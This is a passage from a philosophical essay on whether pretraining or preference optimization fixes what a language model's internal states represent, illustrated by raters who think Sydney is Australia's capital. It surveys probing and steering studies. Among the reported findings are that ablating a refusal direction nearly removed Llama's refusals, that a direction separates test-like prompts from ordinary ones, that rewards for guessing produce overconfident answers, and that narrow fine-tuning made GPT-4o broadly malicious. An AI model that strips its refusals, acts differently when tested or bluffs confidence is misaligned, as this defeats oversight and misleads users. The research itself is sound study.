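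A similar argument seems to apply to children. A child learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia because a teacher says so and marks the answer right. We would normally say that the child has learned something about Australia, although the teacher's belief determined the mark. A defender of the paper's position needs to explain why the model is different. One possible difference is that the child can use the belief outside the classroom, for example by travelling to Canberra to see the parliament, and will find out if it is wrong. A model that only receives judgments from people has no such check. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides one in some areas, since a program runs or fails whatever the raters think, but for a question about geography the check is an answer key that somebody wrote.

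Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the kind of grounding that matters here is the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, but denies that training secures it. On this view, training selects for linguistic adequacy, and its connection to the world comes from the human raters. That dependence does not settle the matter, because Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people for their connection to the world and point out that people depend on one another in the same way. Cojocariu's argument is stronger as a claim about what raters select for, since raters who cannot tell a true answer from one that merely reads well will select for answers that read well.

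Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* also gives linguistic adequacy a central role. It treats a language model as philosophers of science treat a scientific model, such as a map or a set of equations. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. On this view, more than one training stage can contribute to the content. Developers define what is appropriate when they choose the pretraining text, and define it more narrowly when they write example answers and instruct raters. But this account describes what the whole model represents for the people who make and use it. A map of Australia can represent the country for its readers without having internal states about Canberra, so Ruyant's account leaves open whether a pattern of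 activations represents a city, a belief or a likely word.

These positions all describe content in terms that people already have. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that this is a mistake, because training reinforces a model's states under conditions so unlike those that shaped ours. A state might have survived training because it tracked answers that were common in the pretraining text, that hurried raters liked and that an answer key confirmed. If explaining its survival took all three conditions, its content might be a combination of them for which no human language has a word. The state would then be in error only when an answer failed to meet all three conditions, which some false answers would meet.

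## One conflict between stages judged by each theory

Suppose that a base model has an internal state that tracks the capital of the country under discussion. The state takes a value that favours "Paris" when a prompt concerns France and "Canberra" when it concerns Australia. Most of the pretraining text about Australia's capital correctly names Canberra, so matching the actual capitals helped the model predict text, and the state lasted through pretraining for that reason. Developers then apply preference optimization with raters who know most capitals but believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Afterwards, the model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital.

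Some philosophers deny that prediction can give a state the function of tracking capitals. If they are right, the state had no truth-directed function to lose. But if we grant that pretraining gave it one, the question is whether preference optimization removed it.

### Four possible outcomes

The answer depends partly on what the new training did inside the network. There are four main possibilities:

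- Training keeps the old function. The model still names the city that the state favours, which earns reward because raters are right about most countries. A separate correction, triggered by the word "Australia", supplies "Sydney".
- Training keeps the function as a means. Later processing uses the actual capital to work out what raters will accept, even where they are wrong.
- Training leaves the state as a vestige. The state still favours "Canberra", but the model gets its answers by another route, and no reward depends on the state.
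- Training replaces the function. It has rebuilt the state to follow what raters believe, so the state now favours "Sydney" when the prompt concerns Australia.

If the state keeps its old function, all the theories can agree that it still represents capitals. The table shows what each theory implies about the state's content in the other three outcomes. These verdicts apply the theories' definitions and are not positions the philosophers have taken on such a case.

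| Theory | Kept as a means | Left as a vestige | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date (Millikan, Neander) | The capital | The capital | Both the capital and the raters' belief |
| Godfrey-Smith, if only preference optimization is recent | The capital | Nothing | The raters' belief |
| Griffiths, if the stage is too short for idle states to decay | The capital | The capital | Both the capital and the raters' belief |
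| Schwartz, if only preference optimization is recent | The capital | Nothing | The raters' belief |
| Dretske, if learning ends with pretraining | The capital | The capital | The capital |
| Dretske, if learning includes preference optimization | The capital | The capital | A disjunction: the capital or the city raters take for it |
| Shea | The capital | Nothing, while no output depends on it | The raters' belief |

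### Why the verdicts differ

On undated theories, a state never loses a function, so the vestige still represents Canberra as Australia's capital even if nothing has used it since pretraining. If later training has rebuilt the state, it has two functions. When it favours "Sydney", it is wrong about the capital but right about what the raters believe, and neither Millikan's definition nor Neander's ranks one function above the other. Millikan's theory of content does not remove the ambiguity, because the state could be used successfully only if it matched the capital during pretraining and the raters' belief during preference optimization.

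Godfrey-Smith's definition avoids the ambiguity if the recent past includes only preference optimization, but not if it also includes part of pretraining. In the first case, even a state that is useful as a means has a function only if updates during preference optimization corrected errors in it.

Griffiths counts only recent selection, and how far back he counts it depends on how fast a useless part would degenerate. Idle weights decay so slowly at low learning rates that a short preference stage may fall well within that period. If it does, the idle state would, surprisingly, still have the function of tracking capitals. The period would be shorter if updates made for other purposes soon damaged the state.

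On Schwartz's theory, the state loses its function as soon as it has made no recent contribution. If a later stage used a correct answer key and drew on the state again, the state would regain the function without new selection. The theory is harder to apply to the correction that supplies "Sydney". If the correction is part of the state, training has modified the state and may have given it a new function, but if the correction is a separate part, the state is unchanged. Schwartz expects this kind of ambiguity to be rare in biology, because we can usually tell whether a change affects a feather or another part of the body. It may be more common in networks, where researchers have to decide which activations make up one state.

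Dretske's theory might give the state no content. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a state indicates something only if that thing has probability one given the state and certain background conditions. Pretraining text contains mistakes, so the state will sometimes favour the wrong city. Strictly, then, it never indicated the capital and can't have acquired the function of indicating it. A defender could include accurate text among the background conditions, which gives the verdicts in the table. If the learning period ended with pretraining, the state represents capitals in every outcome, and a rebuilt state that favours "Sydney" is wrong. If the period included preference optimization, the state was also taught to favour "Sydney", so its content is a disjunction and it makes no error.

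Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that functions belong first to what a whole system brings about, and that an internal state has the content that best explains how the system does it. Pretraining gives the network the task of producing likely text, and preference optimization adds the task of producing answers that raters approve. A state that contributes to neither task therefore has no content until something uses it. Shea accepts that one system's functions can conflict. For example, some male spiders approach mates that will eat them. The states that guide the approach get their content from how the approach helps produce offspring, while the states that regulate the spider's body can get theirs from how they keep it alive. The conflict doesn't make the content of either set of states ambiguous.

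### How rewarding a false answer can maintain a true state

Williams describes a base model in which a stage that rewards "Sydney" would not work against a state that favours "Canberra". If a prompt calls for text by someone who knows little geography, the model might start from a representation of the actual capital and then adjust its answer away from it. The accurate state would help the model produce a false answer that such a writer would be likely to give.

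Something similar could happen in preference optimization. Suppose raters go wrong only when a capital is much less famous than another city in the same country. They name Sydney for Australia and Istanbul for Turkey, but correctly name Washington for the United States. A network could predict their answers by finding the actual capital and switching to the country's best-known city if that city is much more famous. If the state wrongly favoured "New York" for the United States, the model would say "New York" and lose reward. Training would therefore maintain a state that tracks capitals, even though it rewards false answers about some of them.

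In such a network, the state correctly represents Canberra as Australia's capital, and the falsehood arises in later processing. In pretraining, the state tracked the truth only as a means to prediction. Anyone who agrees that this gave it the function of tracking the truth has accepted that a state can have the function of tracking one thing because doing so helps with another. They therefore can't object that the state lacks this function now merely because tracking the truth has become a means to approval.

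A simple network called ALCOVE, which Shea discusses, shows how a state's content can differ from what training rewards. Shea supposes that the network has been trained to sort objects into two boxes by category, using features such as size and brightness. Only choosing the right box counts as success, but units in the middle layer respond to particular objects, and the network identifies an object before sorting it. Shea concludes that these units represent particular objects, since that best explains how the network sorts them. The success rate alone could not establish this, because confusing two objects from the same category doesn't lower it. Similarly, when raters are right about a country's capital, the reward is the same whether a state tracks the actual capital or what the raters believe it is.

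Because the reward depends on approval, the state's function could be to win approval rather than to track capitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with antelopes whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen. This lets them graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so they are healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. David Papineau proposes picking the most immediate effect at the lowest level of analysis where the part appears as a single unit. By this rule, the haemoglobin is for taking up oxygen, the state is for tracking capitals, and winning approval is a function of the whole network. Philosophers dispute whether the rule settles every case, but biologists need some rule of this kind to distinguish the functions of different organs.

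Under Neander's rule about means for perception, if a visual system responds to light as a means of responding to a distant object, its state represents the object. This does not imply that a state that tracks capitals as a means to approval represents approval. The rule applies only to the causes of a state, and approval comes after the model has answered, so it is not one of them.

### When the argument fails

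The argument depends on how raters go wrong. Suppose that they judge answers about 100 countries, and that in 80 of these the capital is also the best-known city. They know the capitals of *k* of the other 20, and choose the best-known city for the rest. A network that always names the capital will agree with them on

$$80 + k$$

countries, and one that always names the best-known city will agree on

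$$80 + (20 - k) = 100 - k.$$

If *k* is 16, the capital is the approved answer for 96 countries, and the best-known city is the approved answer for 84. If *k* is 4, these figures are reversed. If *k* is zero, fame predicts every answer, so tracking capitals adds nothing. Pretraining has probably already built states that track how famous cities are, so the network may not need to learn a new cue.

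Sometimes the prompt contains a simpler cue that the model can use to earn the reward. If a user writes that they think Australia's capital is Sydney, and raters like answers that agree with the user, the model can copy the city's name without needing any information about Australia. Williams notes a similar possibility for base models, which might rely directly on statistical relations between the names of countries and cities, without an intermediate state that tracks the actual capitals.

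Even when tracking capitals is generally useful, the reward may not keep the state accurate about every country. The network that compares how famous cities are outputs "Sydney" whether its state favours "Canberra" or "Sydney" for Australia, so an error about Australia would not lower its reward the way an error about the United States would. The state could therefore come to match the raters' beliefs about the countries they get wrong, and its function would gradually shift from tracking capitals to tracking those beliefs. To prevent this, some other rewarded answer, such as where Australia's parliament sits, has to depend on which city is the capital.

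Training favors accuracy more strongly in Williams's base model, because the same state can serve many kinds of prompt. The model has to predict "Canberra" in an encyclopedia article and "Sydney" in a confused tourist's diary, so it is useful to represent the correct capital and adjust the prediction for each writer. Preference optimization could favor accuracy for the same reason if only some raters knew the capital and the prompt gave clues about who would be judging. The argument is weakest when every rater makes the same mistake and nothing else the model does depends on the truth.

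### Which part has the function

The whole network, the state that tracks capitals and the processing that uses it can each have a different function. Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who select birds with long tails because they wrongly believe such tails make pigeons fly faster. The tail's function as a product of human design is to make the pigeon faster, but its function as a biological trait is to fool people into thinking it useful, because natural selection can act only on effects a trait really has.

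Mistaken raters are like these breeders. They want the model to name the capital, but on a theory that looks at what training reinforced, the disposition to say "Sydney" has the function of seeming correct to them. The states behind the answer need not all have that function. If the model uses an accurate representation of the capital to produce its answer, that representation contributes to a disposition whose function is to win approval for a false answer.

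Later processing matters because a state can carry several pieces of information, and different users of the state may rely on different ones. Shea's example is the call a chicken makes when it sees a predator. Other chickens use the call as a sign of danger, while the predator uses it as a sign that the chicken has seen it and could easily escape. A network's state might likewise have two contents if one process used it to find the capital and another used it to predict what raters believe.

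However, a state with several uses can still have a single content. People can compare how many tones they have heard with how many objects they have seen, and there is evidence that one part of the brain records the number in both cases. Shea supposes that a separate state records whether the things were tones or objects. The state that records the number then represents just the number, because that explains all its uses better than giving it a different content for each. The same reasoning favours a single content for a state that tracks capitals if a separate state represents which mistakes an audience makes.

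### When a mixed history leaves content unclear

When the prompt is about France, "Paris" is the capital, the likely continuation and the answer raters believe. If training kept the state because it matched all three, the state's history may not determine which of them is its content.

Philosophers have proposed several answers to a similar problem about the frog, whose prey is small, dark, moving and nutritious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nicholas Agar includes all these properties in the content, while Manolo Martínez favours the natural kind that explains why they occur together, roughly a fly. Applied to France, Agar's approach would include both the capital and what people write and believe. Martínez's would favour the fact that Paris is the capital, since this largely explains why the text and the raters agree. His approach helps less when training has rebuilt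 the state to favour "Sydney", because the actual capital doesn't explain the raters' mistake.

Karl Bergman argues that some indeterminacy is acceptable in the frog's case because it resembles ordinary vagueness. That response is more plausible when the state is correct under every candidate content, as with Paris. It is less plausible for a rebuilt state that favours "Sydney", because that state is correct under one candidate and wrong under another. If it is indeterminate which of these contents the state has, it is also indeterminate whether the model has made an internal error.

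Questions that raters get wrong can reduce the uncertainty about what the state represents. If training repeatedly changed the state to match their mistakes, a match with the actual capital no longer explains why the state's new values persist. But if raters got only one question in a hundred wrong, and a separate correction elsewhere in the network handled that mistake, the rest of the state's history would still support the view that it represents the actual capital. The answer depends on both the amount of conflict and where in the network training responded to it.

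### What researchers could measure

The model answers "Sydney" in all four outcomes, so researchers cannot use its answer to distinguish them. They need to find out what the state tracks, whether later processing uses it, and how further training affects it. The table shows what to expect in each outcome as preference optimization continues.

| Outcome | What the state tracks | Does later processing use it? | Reward after removing it | Response to further training |
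|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old function kept | Capitals | Yes, except where the correction takes over | Falls on countries whose capitals raters know | Training repairs damage |
| Kept as a means | Capitals | Yes, to predict what raters accept | Falls on countries whose capitals raters know | Training repairs damage that affects the reward |
| Left as a vestige | Capitals, at first | No | Stays the same | The state drifts or decays slowly, and training does not repair it |
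| Replaced | Raters' beliefs | Yes | Falls | Training maintains the new version, and the old one disappears faster than disuse would cause |

These predictions assume that the model has no backup route when researchers remove the state. If it can answer with the best-known city instead, the reward will fall only for countries where raters know that the capital is a less famous city.

Changing the state's value might distinguish the first two outcomes, though removing the state does not. During a question about Australia, researchers could replace the value that favours "Canberra" with the one that favours "Paris". If a correction triggered by the word "Australia" supplies the answer, the model should still say "Sydney". If the model compares how famous cities are, it should say "Paris", because Paris is at least as famous as Sydney. If the state is a vestige, changing it would not affect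 the answer.

Williams suggests a more general test, in which researchers bring a network's states closer to either the actual relations between countries and capitals or the statistical relations between their names, and see which change improves performance more. The test works only where the two differ, as they may for Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos. If mistaken raters trained the model, its states might instead represent the relations the raters believe in. Performance should then be measured by the raters' approval, since a more accurate state could help the model earn reward without making its answers about Australia any truer.

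An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), which Williams discusses, is a partial version of this test. They trained separate programs to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values those programs associated with the city's actual location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city was in, while pushing them closer helped only a little. This is good evidence that later processing used these activations. But it doesn't show that training kept them because they matched real locations, since the researchers did not test the rival explanation from word statistics. The researchers also scored the answers by whether they were true. Neither model had gone through preference optimization, though, and Williams argues that the success of such models depends on producing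 probable text.

Researchers can interpret the speed of decay only if they know what the training rewards. If developers stopped rewarding answers about capitals, a state that had been useful until then would begin to decay as slowly as a vestige, so slow decay would not show that the state had kept its function. A quick loss would suggest that updates were pushing against the state or damaging it by accident.

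Even a full description of how a finished model works does not show why training kept a state. A state that now helps the model name capitals might have lasted because damaging it also damaged the model's grammar, just as flight feathers might last because they keep birds warm. Shea recommends judging interventions against the conditions in which the behaviour became stable, and treats tests in present conditions as evidence only to the extent that present conditions resemble the earlier ones. For preference optimization, this means using the original prompts and reward model. Researchers would also need saved copies of the network from before, during and after the stage, to damage the state at different points and see whether the original training repaired it.

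## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Developers rarely publish copies of a network from every point in its training, but many release a base model alongside its post-trained version. Researchers can compare the two to find out which internal states remain after post-training and whether the post-trained model still uses them. The most relevant comparisons here examine states that differ between true and false statements, because these are the most likely to have a truth-directed function.

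### Finding a truth direction

A probe is a small program, separate from the language model, that takes some of the model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. The probe never receives the statement, so it has to rely on the activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

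Suppose that a layer's activations consisted of only two numbers. Each statement would then be a point on a sheet of paper, and the true statements might lie mostly to one side of the false ones. An arrow from the false group to the true group would be a truth direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. A common method subtracts one average from the other:

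$$t = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} h(s)$$

Here *T* and *F* are sets of true and false statements, and *h(s)* is the vector of activations for statement *s*. The probe classifies a new statement as true if its activations lie far enough along *t*.

A probe might succeed because of its own training rather than the network's. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a control for this. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 on the trained network. The difference the probes detected between true and false statements must therefore have come from the network's training.

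Pretraining is enough to produce representations that a probe can use to tell true answers from false ones. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 20 base models on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a person served in. Each false answer was true of someone else, so a probe could not identify it from the wording. Probes trained on a million labelled examples misranked about 18 percent of comparisons for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and under 6 percent for the largest.

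A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate, cohere logically with other such states, work in the same way across topics, and help determine the model's output. A probe's accuracy on one set of statements does not establish the other three properties.

It is also risky to infer much from cases where a probe is right and the model is wrong. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave a small open model lists of paired words and asked for the partner of one word. The fully pretrained model failed 272 of 400 trials, and a probe found the right word in 225 of those failures. This result doesn't establish that later layers discarded the answer, as their counterexample shows. In it, a network always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B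 at −1 when B is right and −2 when B is wrong. The network always chooses A, but B's score still shows which answer is right.

To test whether a model uses a state, researchers change that state and observe the output. They can add a direction to the activations (steering), remove the part of the activations that lies along it (ablation), or copy activations from one run into another (patching). If the output changes as predicted, later processing responds to that direction. This doesn't prove that the unmodified model relies on the same direction, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out about their own steering results.

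### One direction in three models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used these methods to compare base models with their post-trained versions, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each, they had the base model, the developer's finished "Instruct" model, and a version that other researchers had trained with supervised fine-tuning only. The two post-trained versions were trained independently, starting from the same base model, so a difference between them cannot be attributed to preference optimization alone.

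The statements were simple and unambiguous. The largest of the six sets used to test the direction had 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Kozhikode is in India". The others covered Spanish vocabulary, inventors' home countries, classes of animals, chemical symbols and general science. For each test set, Du and colleagues computed the truth direction from the other five, so the direction was less likely to reflect a quirk of one kind of sentence.

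The directions from the three Llama models were very similar. To see whether they were also interchangeable, Du and colleagues used the base model's direction on the post-trained models, first to classify statements and then to steer. In the steering test, the model labelled each statement TRUE or FALSE while they added or subtracted the direction in layers 8 to 12. For false statements, they measured the effect as

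$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

where *P* is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and *P̃* is the same quantity after steering. If *P* is −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. A score of 1 would mean that the model called every false statement true with complete confidence. They measured the opposite change for true statements in the same way. The table gives the results for Llama's Instruct model.

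| Statements | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base model's direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Science facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

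The base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own, and slightly better for steering on five of the six sets. Results for Mistral's Instruct model were similar. Du and colleagues left out Mistral's fine-tuned version because it performed no better than chance on these statements.

Of the four possible effects of post-training on a state, these results most clearly count against leaving it as a vestige. Steering an idle state would have no effect, but here steering reversed the model's labels. The results also show that post-training did not replace the direction with an unrelated one. They can't show whether the direction still tracks truth or instead tracks what raters believe, because informed raters would correctly judge statements such as "Kozhikode is in the United States" to be false.

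The labelling task is another limitation, because a model might use the direction when it has to write TRUE or FALSE but not when a user asks for the capital of Australia. Even if the model uses it for both, comparing finished models can't show whether post-training maintained the direction or merely didn't change it.

### Stored facts and refusals

Du and colleagues also used patching to find where each model stores facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then ran it on "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced the activations for one token at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer moved towards TRUE, that position carried relevant information. They repeated this for every token and layer to produce a map for each model. The maps for Llama's base and Instruct models had a correlation of at least 0.98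 with each other on all seven sets of statements.

Activations patched from a base model into its post-trained version almost always worked, but activations patched in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and also developed new ones. A representation that first appeared in post-training has no function from pretraining, so its content has to come from what post-training rewarded or from older representations that it builds on.

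The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues computed this direction for each model by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Llama's Instruct model refused 98 percent of harmful requests. Ablating its own refusal direction cut this to 1 percent, but ablating the base model's direction reduced it only to 95 percent. Adding the Instruct model's own direction during harmless requests made it refuse all of them, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8 percent.

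The contrast shows that these methods can detect a change and that post-training can produce one. But it is less clear-cut than Du and colleagues' summary suggests. In a small Qwen model, ablating the base model's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as much as ablating the model's own direction did. Adding the Llama base model's direction to the fine-tuned version made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. How well a refusal direction carries over evidently depends on the model and the training recipe.

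Refusal may have changed more than truth because Llama's base model had little refusal processing for post-training to build on, as it refused only 21 percent of harmful requests. The truth direction already existed, and post-training may have maintained it because it was useful for giving accurate answers. But post-training could equally have left it alone because nothing in the reward depended on changing it.

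### Models saved at every stage

The open Olmo models let researchers examine each stage of post-training separately. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on a direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones. In both the 7- and the 32-billion-weight models, the direction was almost identical after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and in the finished reasoning model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The base models' directions had similarities of only 0.72 and 0.83 with the later ones (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees).

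Almost all of this direction's change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages preserved the result. If the truth direction behaves the same way, a theory on which only the last stage fixes content would have to derive the direction's content from a stage that hardly changed it, and so would have to rely on maintenance selection. Theories of function also need a way to determine whether a direction that has turned by 44 degrees is the old state modified or a new one.

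Results can also depend on whether researchers use the same probe for every checkpoint. A frozen probe, fitted once and then applied to later checkpoints, tests whether the old direction still carries the information, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint tests whether any direction does. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the information has moved to a different direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the two probes gave different results for post-training on their word-pairing task. Du and colleagues applied the base model's direction to later models unchanged, which is a more demanding test of whether a particular state persists.

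Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to narrow a model's behavior more than it expands it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through all three stages of post-training. During reinforcement learning, the model's activations varied along fewer and fewer directions. After 2,400 steps, it was more likely than before to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256.

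This pattern can arise if training makes rare answers rarer. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts its probability to 0.001, the chance falls to 23 percent. The model improves on problems where it already favoured the right answer, but stops solving some that it used to solve occasionally. On this reading, the stage mostly changes how often the model uses routes that earlier stages built, so it is more likely to maintain or abandon a state than to create one.

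Rewarding a model for correct answers can leave it insensitive to some things that bear on the truth. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well OLMo 3 told good evidence from bad at four points in post-training. Its score for spotting incoherent methods was 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.39 after preference optimization, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Its score for spotting fabricated statistics started at 0.02 and reached only 0.06. If reinforcement learning gives a model's states a truth-directed function, that function may cover only the kinds of error that lowered the model's reward.

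### Confidence and the reward for guessing

Post-training often changes how confident a model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct, so that about 60 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.6 are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made the calibration worse.

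Kalai and colleagues explain the base model's calibration by the pretraining loss. Take the group *A* of all responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability. Let *p̂(A)* be the total probability the model gives them, and *p(A)* their actual share of the training text. Now multiply the model's probabilities for this group by a factor *s*, and rescale so that everything still sums to one. The slope of the loss *L* at *s* = 1 is

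$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

If the model gives the group a probability of 0.7 but the group's share of the text is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so shrinking these probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Training should therefore continue until the group's probability nearly matches its share.

Both quantities in this formula concern text. If 60 percent of the passages that name Australia's capital wrongly give it as "Sydney", a base model that assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated to its training data. GPT-4's good calibration on exam questions is therefore evidence that its training text was mostly reliable on those subjects, not that pretraining optimizes for truth.

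A calibrated base model would write falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors, because some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a network could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presented an earlier version of the argument and noted that post-training reduces such errors but makes the model less calibrated. If the states behind these guesses have only the function of predicting text, the false birthdays involve no malfunction.

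Later stages can reward guessing directly. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being correct can expect *p* points for giving it, so guessing beats admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

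$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. "I don't know" still scores 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | No deduction | Threshold 0.5 (deduct 1) | Threshold 0.9 (deduct 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Their argument is about the tests developers want models to do well on, but a verifier that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive during training. Raters can create it too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference.

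A reward for guessing distorts a model's stated confidence but leaves its knowledge of the facts just as useful. Suppose a network answers many two-choice questions, its favoured answer is right 60 percent of the time, and it can't tell which questions it has got wrong. The favoured answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and the other earns 0.4. The formula for the optimum under a penalty for departing from the earlier model, with β at 0.1, gives the favoured answer a probability of about 0.92, up from 0.6, so the output is badly overconfident. But the network still needs a state that identifies the likelier answer, so the reward favours keeping that state accurate.

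Nobody has found where in the network the change in confidence happens. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. They picked the ten clearest examples in each model before and after post-training, and at least eight of the ten were the same. The shared neurons had barely changed, so they cannot explain the change in confidence.

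### Bypassed machinery

Training can change what a model says without removing the processing behind its old answers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They found vectors in its weights that make insults and swear words more likely when activated. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

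Training hardly changed the toxic vectors. It made small adjustments in earlier layers, which shifted the activations so that they triggered these vectors less. Lee and colleagues then multiplied by ten the weights that control when seven of the vectors become active, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, so the vectors still worked after training.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They set the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-training activity and changed nothing else. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons in the layers they studied, although roughly half of those neurons shifted towards toxicity. The original explanation, that toxicity fell mainly because the toxic neurons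 became less active, was therefore wrong. But the vectors again stayed almost the same, which supports the finding that the original mechanisms survive training.

These vectors are the closest thing to a vestige in the published experiments, but the comparison is uncertain. Lee and colleagues trained on only about 6,000 pairs, far too few for unused weights to decay. The vectors may also still be in use, since the model might need them to predict abusive language in ordinary documents.

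Kalai and colleagues note that post-training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions. It may do this in the same way, by bypassing the routes that produced them.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation of why so much survives post-training. It proposes that a network learns in pretraining to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its text, and that post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe this model as useful but possibly incomplete.

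Post-trained models reuse features from pretraining. A sparse autoencoder trained to break a base model's activations into separate features usually still works on the post-trained version. GPT-4o can become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, and Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the feature that most strongly controls this change also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an axis that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same axis exists in base models.

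The account suggests that training with raters who think Sydney is the capital of Australia could turn the Assistant into a character who shares their mistake. Marks and colleagues discuss a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the error deliberately or may believe it too. Similarly, the network's state might survive post-training, still representing Canberra as the capital, and be used to write a believable mistake. Or the network's own state might now favour "Sydney", which would mean that post-training has changed what the state tracks.

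Marks and colleagues think the view is too strong in its strictest form, which holds that fine-tuning only changes the probability the network assigns to each kind of writer. Pretraining would then fix the content of every state that tracks the world, and post-training would only affect how the model uses those states. One of their experiments supports them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which the user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes. In one version, the model gave an 88 percent probability to the result that selected the preferred task and 1 percent to the other, and the pattern held across many variants. The base model typically gave each result about 50 percent. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin, not just the Assistant's replies.

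Post-training may also create new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles learn to do things that the base model could not, and they expect more reinforcement learning to make post-trained models less like their base models. They also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will find the pretraining features more often and overestimate how much of the model's content comes from pretraining.

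Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to the forelimbs of vertebrates, whose bones evolution adapted from those of a common ancestor. The comparison is apt, but it also shows why a state's persistence is not enough to determine its content. A bat's wing contains versions of the same bones as a human arm, but only the wing has the function of flying. Similarly, a truth direction could pass intact from a base model to its post-trained version and acquire a different function there. Whether its function changes depends on what later training rewarded, and the clearest cases would be those in which that training rewarded false answers.

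## Experiments that reward something other than truth

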